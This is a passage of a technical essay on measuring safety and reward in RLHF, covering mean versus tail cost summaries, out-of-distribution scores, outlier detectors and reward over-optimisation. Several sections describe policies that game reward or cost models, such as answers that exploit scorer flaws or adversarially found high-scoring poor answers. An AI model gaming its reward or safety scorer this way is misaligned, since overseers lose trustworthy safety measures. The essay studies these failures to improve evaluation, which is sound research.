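| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 81% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 69% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 94% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 37% | 22.0% |
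| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 73% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 35% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 86% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF policy built from Alpaca-7B is a real case like System A. Its mean cost is −12.50, but the cost model scores about one in eleven of its answers as unsafe, and GPT-4o judged 19 of 100 answers unsafe.

In the batch results and the first safety column, an answer counts as "unsafe" if it gets a positive score from the same cost model that guided RePO's training. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's flaws would look safe by this measure. GPT-4o is a more independent judge because it supplied none of the training costs. It rated fewer answers safe than the cost model did for every trained policy, but it still rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF, by 13 percentage points on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for both base models.

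It is less clear how much of that gain comes from clipping the costs. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the clipping alone, but their Safe RLHF baseline for Alpaca-7B was a policy PKU-Alignment had already released. They trained both Llama3.2-3B policies themselves, but with a learning rate 2.5 times higher for RePO. The batch experiments are more direct evidence because both methods started from the same policy and used the same prompts.

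Constraining every answer also has risks. Pandit and colleagues kept their constraint on the average, arguing that the worst violation would dominate a per-answer version and make training brittle. Errors in the cost model also matter more after clipping. In a plain average, scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel out. With clipping, a safe answer wrongly scored above zero still adds its full score to the average, while errors that lower a score often have no effect. The Beaver cost model has scored many safe answers above zero, so RePO may teach a policy to avoid harmless answers that merely sound alarming.

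### What to report instead of the mean

An evaluator can summarise a list of costs in several other ways. The table applies some of them to Systems A and B.

| Summary of the costs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −10 | −4 |
| Share above zero | 10% | 0% |
| Mean after setting negative costs to zero | 0.8 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 8 | −4 |
| 85th percentile | −12 | −4 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 8 | −4 |
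| Mean of the worst 30% | −5.3 | −4 |

The share of answers with a cost above zero is the easiest measure to defend, because it uses only the sign of each cost, which is what the safety labels trained. It ignores severity, so an answer at 0.1 counts the same as one at 8. It is also affected by the cost model's classification errors. If the model gets one sign in seven wrong, a difference between 2% and 4% unsafe may come entirely from those errors.

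Averaging the clipped costs accounts for severity, but the evaluator then has to trust the sizes of the positive costs. One answer with a cost of 8 counts as much as 80 answers with a cost of 0.1, and comparisons between answers provide little evidence that the first is 80 times as harmful as each of the others.

A percentile, which financial analysts call value at risk, requires only the order of the costs, but it doesn't measure the answers beyond the cut-off. System A looks excellent at the 85th percentile because all its harmful answers are in the top 10% of costs. Requiring the 95th percentile to be at or below zero is the same test as allowing at most 5% of answers to have a positive cost.

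The mean of the worst few per cent, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes those answers. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives the example of the average loss for the worst-off 15% of a population. Developers can also train on CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of reinforcement learning that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, whereas ordinary training maximises the average over all responses.

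CVaR prevents safety compensation only if the chosen fraction is small enough. The worst 20% of A's answers are ten at 8 and ten at −12, so their mean of −2 would pass a threshold of zero. With the worst 25% the two systems tie at −4, and with any larger fraction A looks safer again. An evaluator who doesn't know the share of harmful answers should therefore report CVaR for several fractions, or also report the share of answers scoring above zero. CVaR also depends on the cost model's highest scores, and a single answer wrongly scored at 50 could dominate the result.

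These summaries reveal harmful answers only if the cost model gives those answers high costs. If it wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of −12, only a check by people or by another judge can reveal it.

### Constraints on the whole distribution

Another approach is to compare two systems' costs at every percentile. One system is better by this test, called first-order stochastic dominance, if its cost is at least as low as the other's at every percentile and lower somewhere. Neither A nor B dominates, because A has lower costs over the first 90% and higher costs over the last 10%. The test leaves them unranked, which is more sensible than declaring A the winner.

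Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, turn this comparison into a training constraint. Strict dominance is hard to optimise, so they add up the gaps at the percentiles where the new policy's cost is lower than the starting policy's. They then require the average gap to reach a set value, which is 10 in their experiments.

The relaxed constraint allows safety compensation again because it ignores the percentiles where the new policy is worse. Suppose B is the starting policy and A is the new one. A's costs are lower by 8 over 90% of the distribution, so the average gap is 7.2, and A would meet a required gap of 7 despite its ten new harmful answers. The paper's guarantee holds in full only when the new policy is no longer worse at any percentile, which the researchers say typically happens near the end of training. They also offer weighted versions, including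 one that counts only the upper percentiles, as CVaR does. With all the weight on the worst 10%, A's average gap would be zero and it would fail.

Their results with Qwen2.5-3B include a real case where the mean cost and the share of costs above zero favor different methods. The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, by about 9% of the reduction Safe RLHF had made from the starting policy. Yet their cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version with equal weights.

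Two things weaken this result. First, the researchers say they trained their cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. If that means they left out the sign terms, the percentages depend on a partly arbitrary zero. Second, the independent evidence is weak. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR policy less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Those rates varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs.

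### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A sample of answers gives only an estimate of any of these summaries, so some researchers add a statistical guarantee. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final safety test. After training, they score the policy's answers to these prompts and compute an upper bound on the mean cost:

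sample mean + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. The algorithm releases the policy only if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, with a threshold of zero, the method never returned a policy that broke the limit. In a second experiment, the researchers tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. Their method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

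However, the guarantee concerns the mean, so System A can pass. A's costs have a standard deviation of about 6. With 100 answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound on its mean is about −9.2. At a threshold of −9, A would pass even though one in ten of its answers is harmful, and B would fail. Testing more prompts would only make A more certain to pass.

The guarantee also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and it does not account for errors in the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues left out the sign terms when they trained that model, so their thresholds don't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

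Other methods give guarantees about the tail. *Prompt Risk Control* puts an upper bound on the whole curve of percentiles at a chosen confidence level, then uses it to bound value at risk or CVaR. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) aims to control the tail of human toxicity scores, using machine scores to decide which answers to let through. This method depends much less on the machine scorer being accurate, because it uses human scores to measure how often that scorer misses a toxic answer.

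The experiment in that paper, though, used scores from an existing toxicity classifier instead of new human ratings, and a copy of the classifier retrained on a biased sample served as the machine annotator. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of stand-in to test a version of the method for toxicity whose tail changes over time.

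### Mean costs in recent papers

Constraints on mean cost are still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Safe RLHF constraint on expected cost as its standard problem and takes its costs from Beaver's unified cost model. The reporting is more careful in the two papers on high-confidence and distributional constraints, which give the share of safe answers and a separate judge's verdicts.

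By contrast, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the mean cost and also use it to compare systems. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, they use best-of-n, picking the answer with the highest reward − λ × cost. They choose λ so that the mean cost meets a threshold, then plot each system's mean helpfulness against its mean cost.

The threshold was −4 for Llama-3.2-3B because its mean cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because it needed a more permissive limit. These thresholds describe what each model could achieve, so an evaluator should not read them as two levels of acceptable harm.

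With 20 answers per prompt, raising λ from 0.6 to 17.4 lowered the Llama model's mean cost only from −4.13 to −4.52. The mean doesn't show whether that small drop came from removing harmful answers or from choosing safe answers with even lower costs.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-n answers barely changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models' scores. They therefore recommend using the Beaver models to assess the trade-off. That may be right, but the judge's ratings would also have stayed flat if the lower mean cost came mostly from answers that were already safe. The share of answers with costs above zero at each value of λ would help distinguish these explanations.

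## What it means for a score to leave the training range

Any summary of scores, such as a mean or percentile, assumes that the scoring model had some basis for judging the answers. Researchers often say that this basis fails when a score is "out of range" or an answer is "out of distribution", but they use these phrases for three different situations: the score falls outside the interval of scores seen on held-out data, the answer is unlike those in the training data, or a person or algorithm picked the answer because it scored well. The three often occur together when developers train a policy hard against a reward model, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

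### Three ways to leave the range

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 held-out answers with a reward model and the results run from −8 to 9.

A user then asks for help with a condolence note. The policy writes only one reply, so nobody selects it for its score. It is a good note, warm and clear and much like hundreds in the training data, and it scores 9.3, a record. Such records are expected by chance. If new answers come from the same source as the 10,000 held-out answers, each has a 1 in 10,001 chance of outscoring all of them, so an evaluator who scores a million new answers should expect about 100 to do so.

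Suppose someone types "teapot seventeen because lantern of the" as the answer to a question about tax, and it scores 0.7, near the middle of the training range. The score looks normal, even though the answer resembles nothing in the training data, because a reward model outputs a number for any text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives an extreme demonstration, using ten highly ranked public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Each model produced a complete ranking of its vocabulary.

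Finally, the developer draws four answers to a question about boiling eggs and keeps the one with the highest score, 3.1. Both the answer and the score are ordinary, but 3.1 probably overstates the answer's quality a little, because answers that the model scores too high are more likely to be kept.

Unlike with the other two answers, neither the text nor the score of the egg answer shows the problem. The same answer would have scored 3.1 if it had been the only one the developer sampled. An evaluator can find out that it was selected only by asking how it was produced.

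The evaluator's mean harm cost of −12 may not be a record low, since one Beaver cost model gives a plain greeting −10.75. If the developers trained the policy to lower that cost, its answers were certainly selected for low cost, but the −12 doesn't show whether they are also unlike the training answers.

### Why a network gives large scores far from its data

The last layer of a typical reward model is linear. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This sum has no built-in upper or lower limit. Training directly adjusts only the scores of the training answers, and the scores of other answers depend on how the network generalizes.

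Most of the theory about behavior outside the training range concerns simpler networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a single ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so once an input moves far enough in one direction, it passes the last bend and the output continues in a straight line.

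*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because the outputs still grow without limit. The equivalent for a reward model is a score gap that keeps widening until the Bradley-Terry probability is practically 1. The paper also shows that radial basis function networks, whose output depends on how close an input is to stored examples, avoid this problem by spreading their confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all of those examples.

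Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the location of the last bend usually makes little difference, although it could in principle lie a long way out. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time, so the networks had become nearly linear almost immediately. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained on squared error, the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

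Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true function is also linear. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear functions well, provided the training data covered all directions, but did badly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Coverage fails when certain combinations of features never appear in the data, as in their example of an image collection where camels appear only in deserts. Preference data would have a similar gap if it contained almost no confident answers that were wrong.

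Suppose labellers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and tended to prefer the longer ones, so a reward model trained on their choices adds 1 point for every 100 words. If that trend continues in a straight line, a 3,000-word answer scores 27 points more than a 300-word answer of the same kind. But the labellers never saw an answer that long, and most readers would lose patience well before the end.

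Many language models use smooth units such as the GELU in place of ReLUs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU, far out, flattens to zero on one side and is a straight line on the other.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to a reward model for text. Text can't be scaled up indefinitely, because an answer is a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values are bounded. Language models also repeatedly rescale their features to a standard size, with an operation such as layer normalisation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such operation anywhere in an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence on squared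 error, keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's small experiments, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off.

So scores can be limited even when the final layer isn't, but the limit may be too high to be useful. For example, suppose a final layer reads 4,096 features, normalised so that their root mean square is 1, and every weight has a size of 0.02. The highest possible score is then 4,096 × 0.02, or about 82, while the training answers might all have scored between −10 and 10. Ziomek and colleagues likewise warn that their bound, which grows with the number of training examples, may be loose.

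The theory explains why nothing pulls a score back towards neutral when the network has no relevant data. It doesn't predict whether a particular strange answer will score high, low or in the middle, but an optimiser can find the ones that score high. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that were poor, unlike the training data and highly scored. They report that the policy reliably found such answers for large reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. These answers were selected for their high scores as well as being unfamiliar, so they are a worst case and only weak evidence of how a strange answer written by a user would score.

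### Looking up the score's percentile

The easiest detector to run compares a new score with the held-out scores. It would flag the condolence note, which was fine, and pass both the nonsense about teapots and the selected answer about eggs.

The comparison is more informative within a prompt, because reward models score answers to some prompts higher than answers to others for reasons unrelated to quality. An evaluator could draw 200 answers to the same prompt from the starting model, score them, and see where the new answer ranks. But once an answer beats all 200, its rank doesn't show how unusual it is, because a score one point above the previous maximum gets the same rank as a score thirty points above it.

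Hein and colleagues conclude from their theorem that methods that use only a classifier's output cannot recognise inputs far from the training data, because the outputs there can look just like confident, correct ones. Computing a better statistic from the output won't fix this, so a detector for unfamiliar answers needs other information.

### Checking how likely the wording is

One candidate is the probability of the new answer's text, which a developer can estimate with a language model fitted to the answers in the reward model's training data. The total probability can't be used directly because it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of one half, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10^−60, however ordinary it is. Detectors therefore use an average over tokens or look for individual tokens that are very unlikely.

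*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. Its reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, adds a layer that outputs a score, and learns both tasks from the preference data. The implementation treats a token as "unsupported" if its predicted probability is 1 in 10,000 or less, and an answer as unsupported if it contains any such token.

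To test the idea, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models, so the researchers could check the small models on any answer without asking people. They then trained a policy against a small reward model with ordinary reinforcement learning and collected the policy's answers throughout training. They paired each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the small and large reward models scored the same answer higher. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two reward models agreed, in three runs with different random seeds.

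| Run | Supported answers | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The small model did about as well on supported answers as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported answers, it lost about three-fifths of its advantage over random guessing, which would agree half the time.

That is a large drop, but unfamiliar wording may not be the only cause. The share of unsupported answers rose during training, so these answers came disproportionately from a policy that had been trained for longer to raise its score, and this selection for high scores could also have lowered the accuracy. Length is another possible cause. If one token in a thousand falls below the threshold in normal text, the rule will flag 5% of 50-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers, and ordinary training drove this policy's answers towards the maximum length.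 The comparison separates answers only by support, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with another neural network, which is likely to be more consistent than people.

The threshold must be loose enough to allow legitimate rare words, such as the correct name of an obscure drug, but strict enough to catch strange text. Dai, Chen and colleagues also used their detector during training, giving unsupported tokens a very low value. Thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million worked well, while progress was slower at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million.

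Some bad answers are probable enough to pass at any sensible threshold. A sentence repeated fifty times becomes very predictable after the first few repeats, and flattery mostly uses common words. Hein and colleagues mention a similar problem in image research, where models of the data's distribution gave high density to images from outside it.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Another approach compares the network's internal features for a new answer with its features for a set of reference answers. Ordinary distance is misleading here because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each departure in units of its usual spread and allowing for correlations between features. Its square is

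d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the list of features for the new answer, μ is the reference average and Σ is the reference covariance matrix. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a new answer is 2 units from the average on both. The first contributes 1 to d² and the second contributes 16, for a total of 17. If the features follow a normal distribution, only about 1 reference answer in 5,000 is that far out.

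Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector from this distance. It flags an answer if fewer than, say, 1% of reference answers would lie as far away. They use the share of flagged answers, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, to monitor training for problems. Across four language models and 15 datasets, score-hacking answers were clear outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to the reference set.

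The researchers got this result with a reward model trained to compress each answer and discard whatever didn't help predict preferences, and they measured distances using the compressed versions. The features of a downloaded reward model may not separate answers as neatly. The researchers also measured distance from the policy's answers before reinforcement learning, not from the reward model's training answers. The distance therefore shows how far the policy has moved in the reward model's representation, and a new kind of improvement could in principle look like an outlier too.

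A related method measures distance from the training comparisons themselves. It treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and computes how uncertain the score is as a result:

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H sums, over all training pairs, the products of the differences between the two answers' features. In directions where compared answers often differed, H is large and the uncertainty is small. Where they never differed, only the analyst's prior limits the uncertainty. This includes the per-prompt constants, because any feature shared by both answers to a prompt cancels in the difference and so remains uncertain.

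Distance in raw features can miss changes that alter a reward model's preference. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers reworded answers without changing their meaning until the model's preference flipped. The difference between the original and reworded answers was nearly invisible in the network's raw features. It became easy to detect after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrote those features as a much longer list of mostly zeros. The reworded answers would look familiar to any reader, and a detector based on raw distance would probably miss them.

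### Asking several reward models

Several reward models trained on the same data should give an answer similar scores if the data determine how good it is. Otherwise, each model extrapolates, and its score depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initialization. Differing scores within an ensemble can therefore indicate that an answer is unlike the training data.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The mid-sized ones averaged 69.3% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time. The models disagreed more as reinforcement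 learning proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the model used to select outputs also tended to overrate those outputs, while reward models from other pretraining runs scored them significantly lower. This is a problem for most developers, who can afford several fine-tuning runs but not several pretraining runs.

A developer who wants to train on an ensemble has to turn its scores into one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper without experiments, show that the usual recipes are special cases of

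effective score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

where β controls how cautious the result is. They suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the plain average, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, each scored by five reward models that share a common zero.

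| Rule | Scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Scores 9, 9, 9, 9, −1 | Scores 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 6 | −1 | 9 |
| Full formula, β = 5 | 6 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Average − variance/2β, β = 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Average − variance/2β, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 9 |

In the middle column, one model's low score puts the answer below its rival under every rule except the plain average. At β = 1, the variance rule lowers the score too much, taking it below the lowest score from any single model. Small ensembles also estimate variance badly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at about 71% with five members, and by their formula, reducing it to 10% would take about 200.

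The worse problem is in the last column, where all five models overrate an answer, so every rule returns 9 and the disagreement is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example, in which every model in the ensemble gave a positive rating to a wordy reply that didn't respond to the user. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over more reward models removes their independent errors, but that if the models share a bias, the trained policy converges on whatever the biased average favours. So agreement among models trained on the same labels is only weak evidence that an answer is good.

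Some alternatives to ensembles need less compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: two sorts of ensemble, the uncertain final layer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and records how much the score changes. It uses three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs for training and RewardBench, a public benchmark, for testing. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting network had more effect than the choice of method. Methods that leave most of the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

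For two representative network sizes, every method's preference probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower bounds on those probabilities had an average error below 1 point, but that measure penalises a bound only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so a method that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would get a perfect result. The researchers therefore ranked methods by a separate score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. They ran all these tests on fixed benchmark answers and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which method would remain reliable when a policy is trained to maximise the reward score.

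### Predicting an interval

A reward model can also learn to output a range. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict quantiles of the rating that an answer would receive (a value that 10% of ratings should fall below, one that 20% should fall below, and so on). For the 90% quantile, predicting 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and predicting 1 point too high adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The median serves as the score, and the distance between an upper and a lower quantile shows how uncertain it is.

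Predicted quantiles can be wrong, so Pan and colleagues correct them with a conformal procedure. They set aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. For each answer in this calibration set, they count how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must include to reach the actual rating. With 999 calibration answers and a coverage target of 90%, they would take the 900th smallest count and use that many bands for every new answer. The intervals still vary in width because the bands are wider where the network's predictions are more uncertain.

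The guarantee holds because a new answer from the same distribution as the 999 calibration answers is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it needs no more bands than the 900th is therefore at least 90%. This is true however good or bad the network is, but a bad network produces wide intervals.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the intervals identify trustworthy scores. For each method, they took the half of the test answers with the highest confidence and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method's scores explained in that half.

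| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Knowing which scores to trust clearly helps, but other methods provide most of the same gain. The comparison between methods is a little loose because each was graded on the half it chose. It also measures prediction error rather than how often the intervals contained the rating, which is what the conformal step is supposed to guarantee. The abstract adds that the method reduces reward hacking, but all the reported experiments are offline, with no policy trained against the model.

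That omission matters because policy training breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose the intervals contain the rating for 90% of calibration answers, and half of the misses (5% of all answers) are padded answers that the model overrates. A policy that learns to pad half its answers will lower coverage to about 47%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the new answers because they come from a different distribution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy training may affect reliability, and they leave recalibration during training to future work.

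In principle, a developer could reuse the old calibration answers by giving more weight to those the trained policy is more likely to write. This works only while the policy still writes the kinds of answers that the calibration set contains. After that, someone has to rate new answers, as Safe RLHF did by collecting fresh labels in each of its three rounds. The new intervals apply to the policy that wrote those answers, and they start to go out of date as soon as its training resumes.

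## Why the highest scores overstate quality

Best-of-n and policy training both select answers for their high scores, so those scores overstate quality, even if the model is right on average and every answer resembles its training data.

### How much of a high score is error

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, quality with variance 1 and the error with variance v. Zero is the average for answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels.

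Take v = 1 and an answer that scores 4. It might have a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of 2 and an error of 2. The likelihood of a value x under this normal distribution is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the first combination has a likelihood proportional to e^(−8) and the second to e^(−4), which is 55 times as large. Two fairly unusual values are a likelier explanation than one very unusual value. The even split is the most likely of all, and it is also the average. For any v,

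expected quality given a score of p = p / (1 + v)

so with v = 1 a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 2. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a more general version of the formula to explain part of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimizing for a higher score partly selects for error, in proportion to the error's share of the score's variance.

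A scoring model with a v of 1 puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. The Safe RLHF team considers roughly this accuracy acceptable, so a v of 1 is not a pessimistic assumption. Some of the apparent mistakes in accuracy tests come from the labellers, though, so the model's own error may be smaller.

The same correction applies to low costs. If the answers to a prompt have an average cost of −6 and half the variance in their costs is error, an answer scored at −12 has an expected error-free cost of −9. To make this correction, an evaluator needs the average cost of comparable answers and an estimate of v, and a results table that reports only −12 includes neither.

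### Best-of-n and the optimiser's curse

The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Scores in this model have a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so multiplying these averages by √(1 + v) gives the average highest score. Dividing the result by 1 + v gives the average quality of the highest-scoring item.

| Error variance v | Winning score, n = 10 | Its quality | Winning score, n = 1,000 | Its quality |
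|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The least accurate scoring model gives the highest winning scores but selects the worst answers. With v = 1, going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the overstatement from 1.09 to 2.29. Under these assumptions, heavier selection still improves quality and never lowers it, but quality rises by less than the score does.

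Decision analysts know this effect from choosing between investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

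The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better, because fewer choices then depend on error, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, because the earlier figure came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism"; the simplest such adjustment is dividing by 1 + v.

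A pass mark has a similar effect even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes an AI system worse by an amount e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is right on average, but if the developer accepts the change only when it appears to help, the accepted measurements are too favourable by an average of about 1.53e. A filter that releases only answers below a set cost would bias their cost scores in the same way.

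Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this bias. If every answer in a results table is the best of ten and v = 1, the mean score is 1.09 too high whether the table covers a hundred prompts or a million. To remove the bias, the evaluator has to rescore the chosen answers with human raters or a model whose errors are unrelated to those of the model that chose them.

### When a few errors are enormous

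The formula depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the scoring model, and that the error in its score is then equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. All other errors are normal with v = 1.

| Score | Share of answers at this score that triggered the flaw | Expected quality | Expected quality without the flaw |
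|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 22% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 88% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Up to a score of 5, the flaw makes almost no difference. At 8, nearly every answer has triggered it, and expected quality is only average. Discounting the scores by a fixed percentage can't correct this, because above about 5 a higher score predicts a worse answer. For a cost model the signs are reversed, so a cost far below all the others may be weaker evidence of safety than a moderately low one.

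The flaw affects best-of-n more as n grows. The winner's average quality is about 1.1 for n = 10, 1.7 for n = 100, 1.5 for n = 1,000 and 0.1 for n = 10,000. A developer who tested up to n = 100 would have seen only improvement. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average quality of best-of-n answers by at most nδ times the range of quality. Such a flaw barely changes average quality until n approaches 1/δ, so a test with n answers per prompt cannot show that a larger n is safe.

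The flaw in this example is a simplified version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A model that scores texts of limited length can't strictly have heavy-tailed errors, because it has only finitely many possible scores. But in practice it only matters whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits the scores over a wide enough range.

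How strongly a high score indicates quality depends on the tail of the error distribution. A score of 100 could come from an answer of average quality (0) with an error of 100, or from an answer of quality 1 with an error of 99. If errors are normal with variance 1, an error of 100 is about 10^43 times less likely than an error of 99, so the score is overwhelming evidence for the better answer. Under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, whose tail is exponential, an error of 100 is 2.7 times less likely. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, it is only 4% less likely, so the score barely distinguishes the two answers.

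Gui and colleagues prove a theorem about this comparison, assuming that quality has a maximum and that errors are independent of quality. As the score rises, expected quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off partway with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

If quality has no maximum, the effect of optimisation also depends on how heavy the tail of quality is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful as long as quality has a heavier tail than the error, because an extreme score then probably comes from an exceptional answer. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to quality's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

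### What a KL penalty can't prevent

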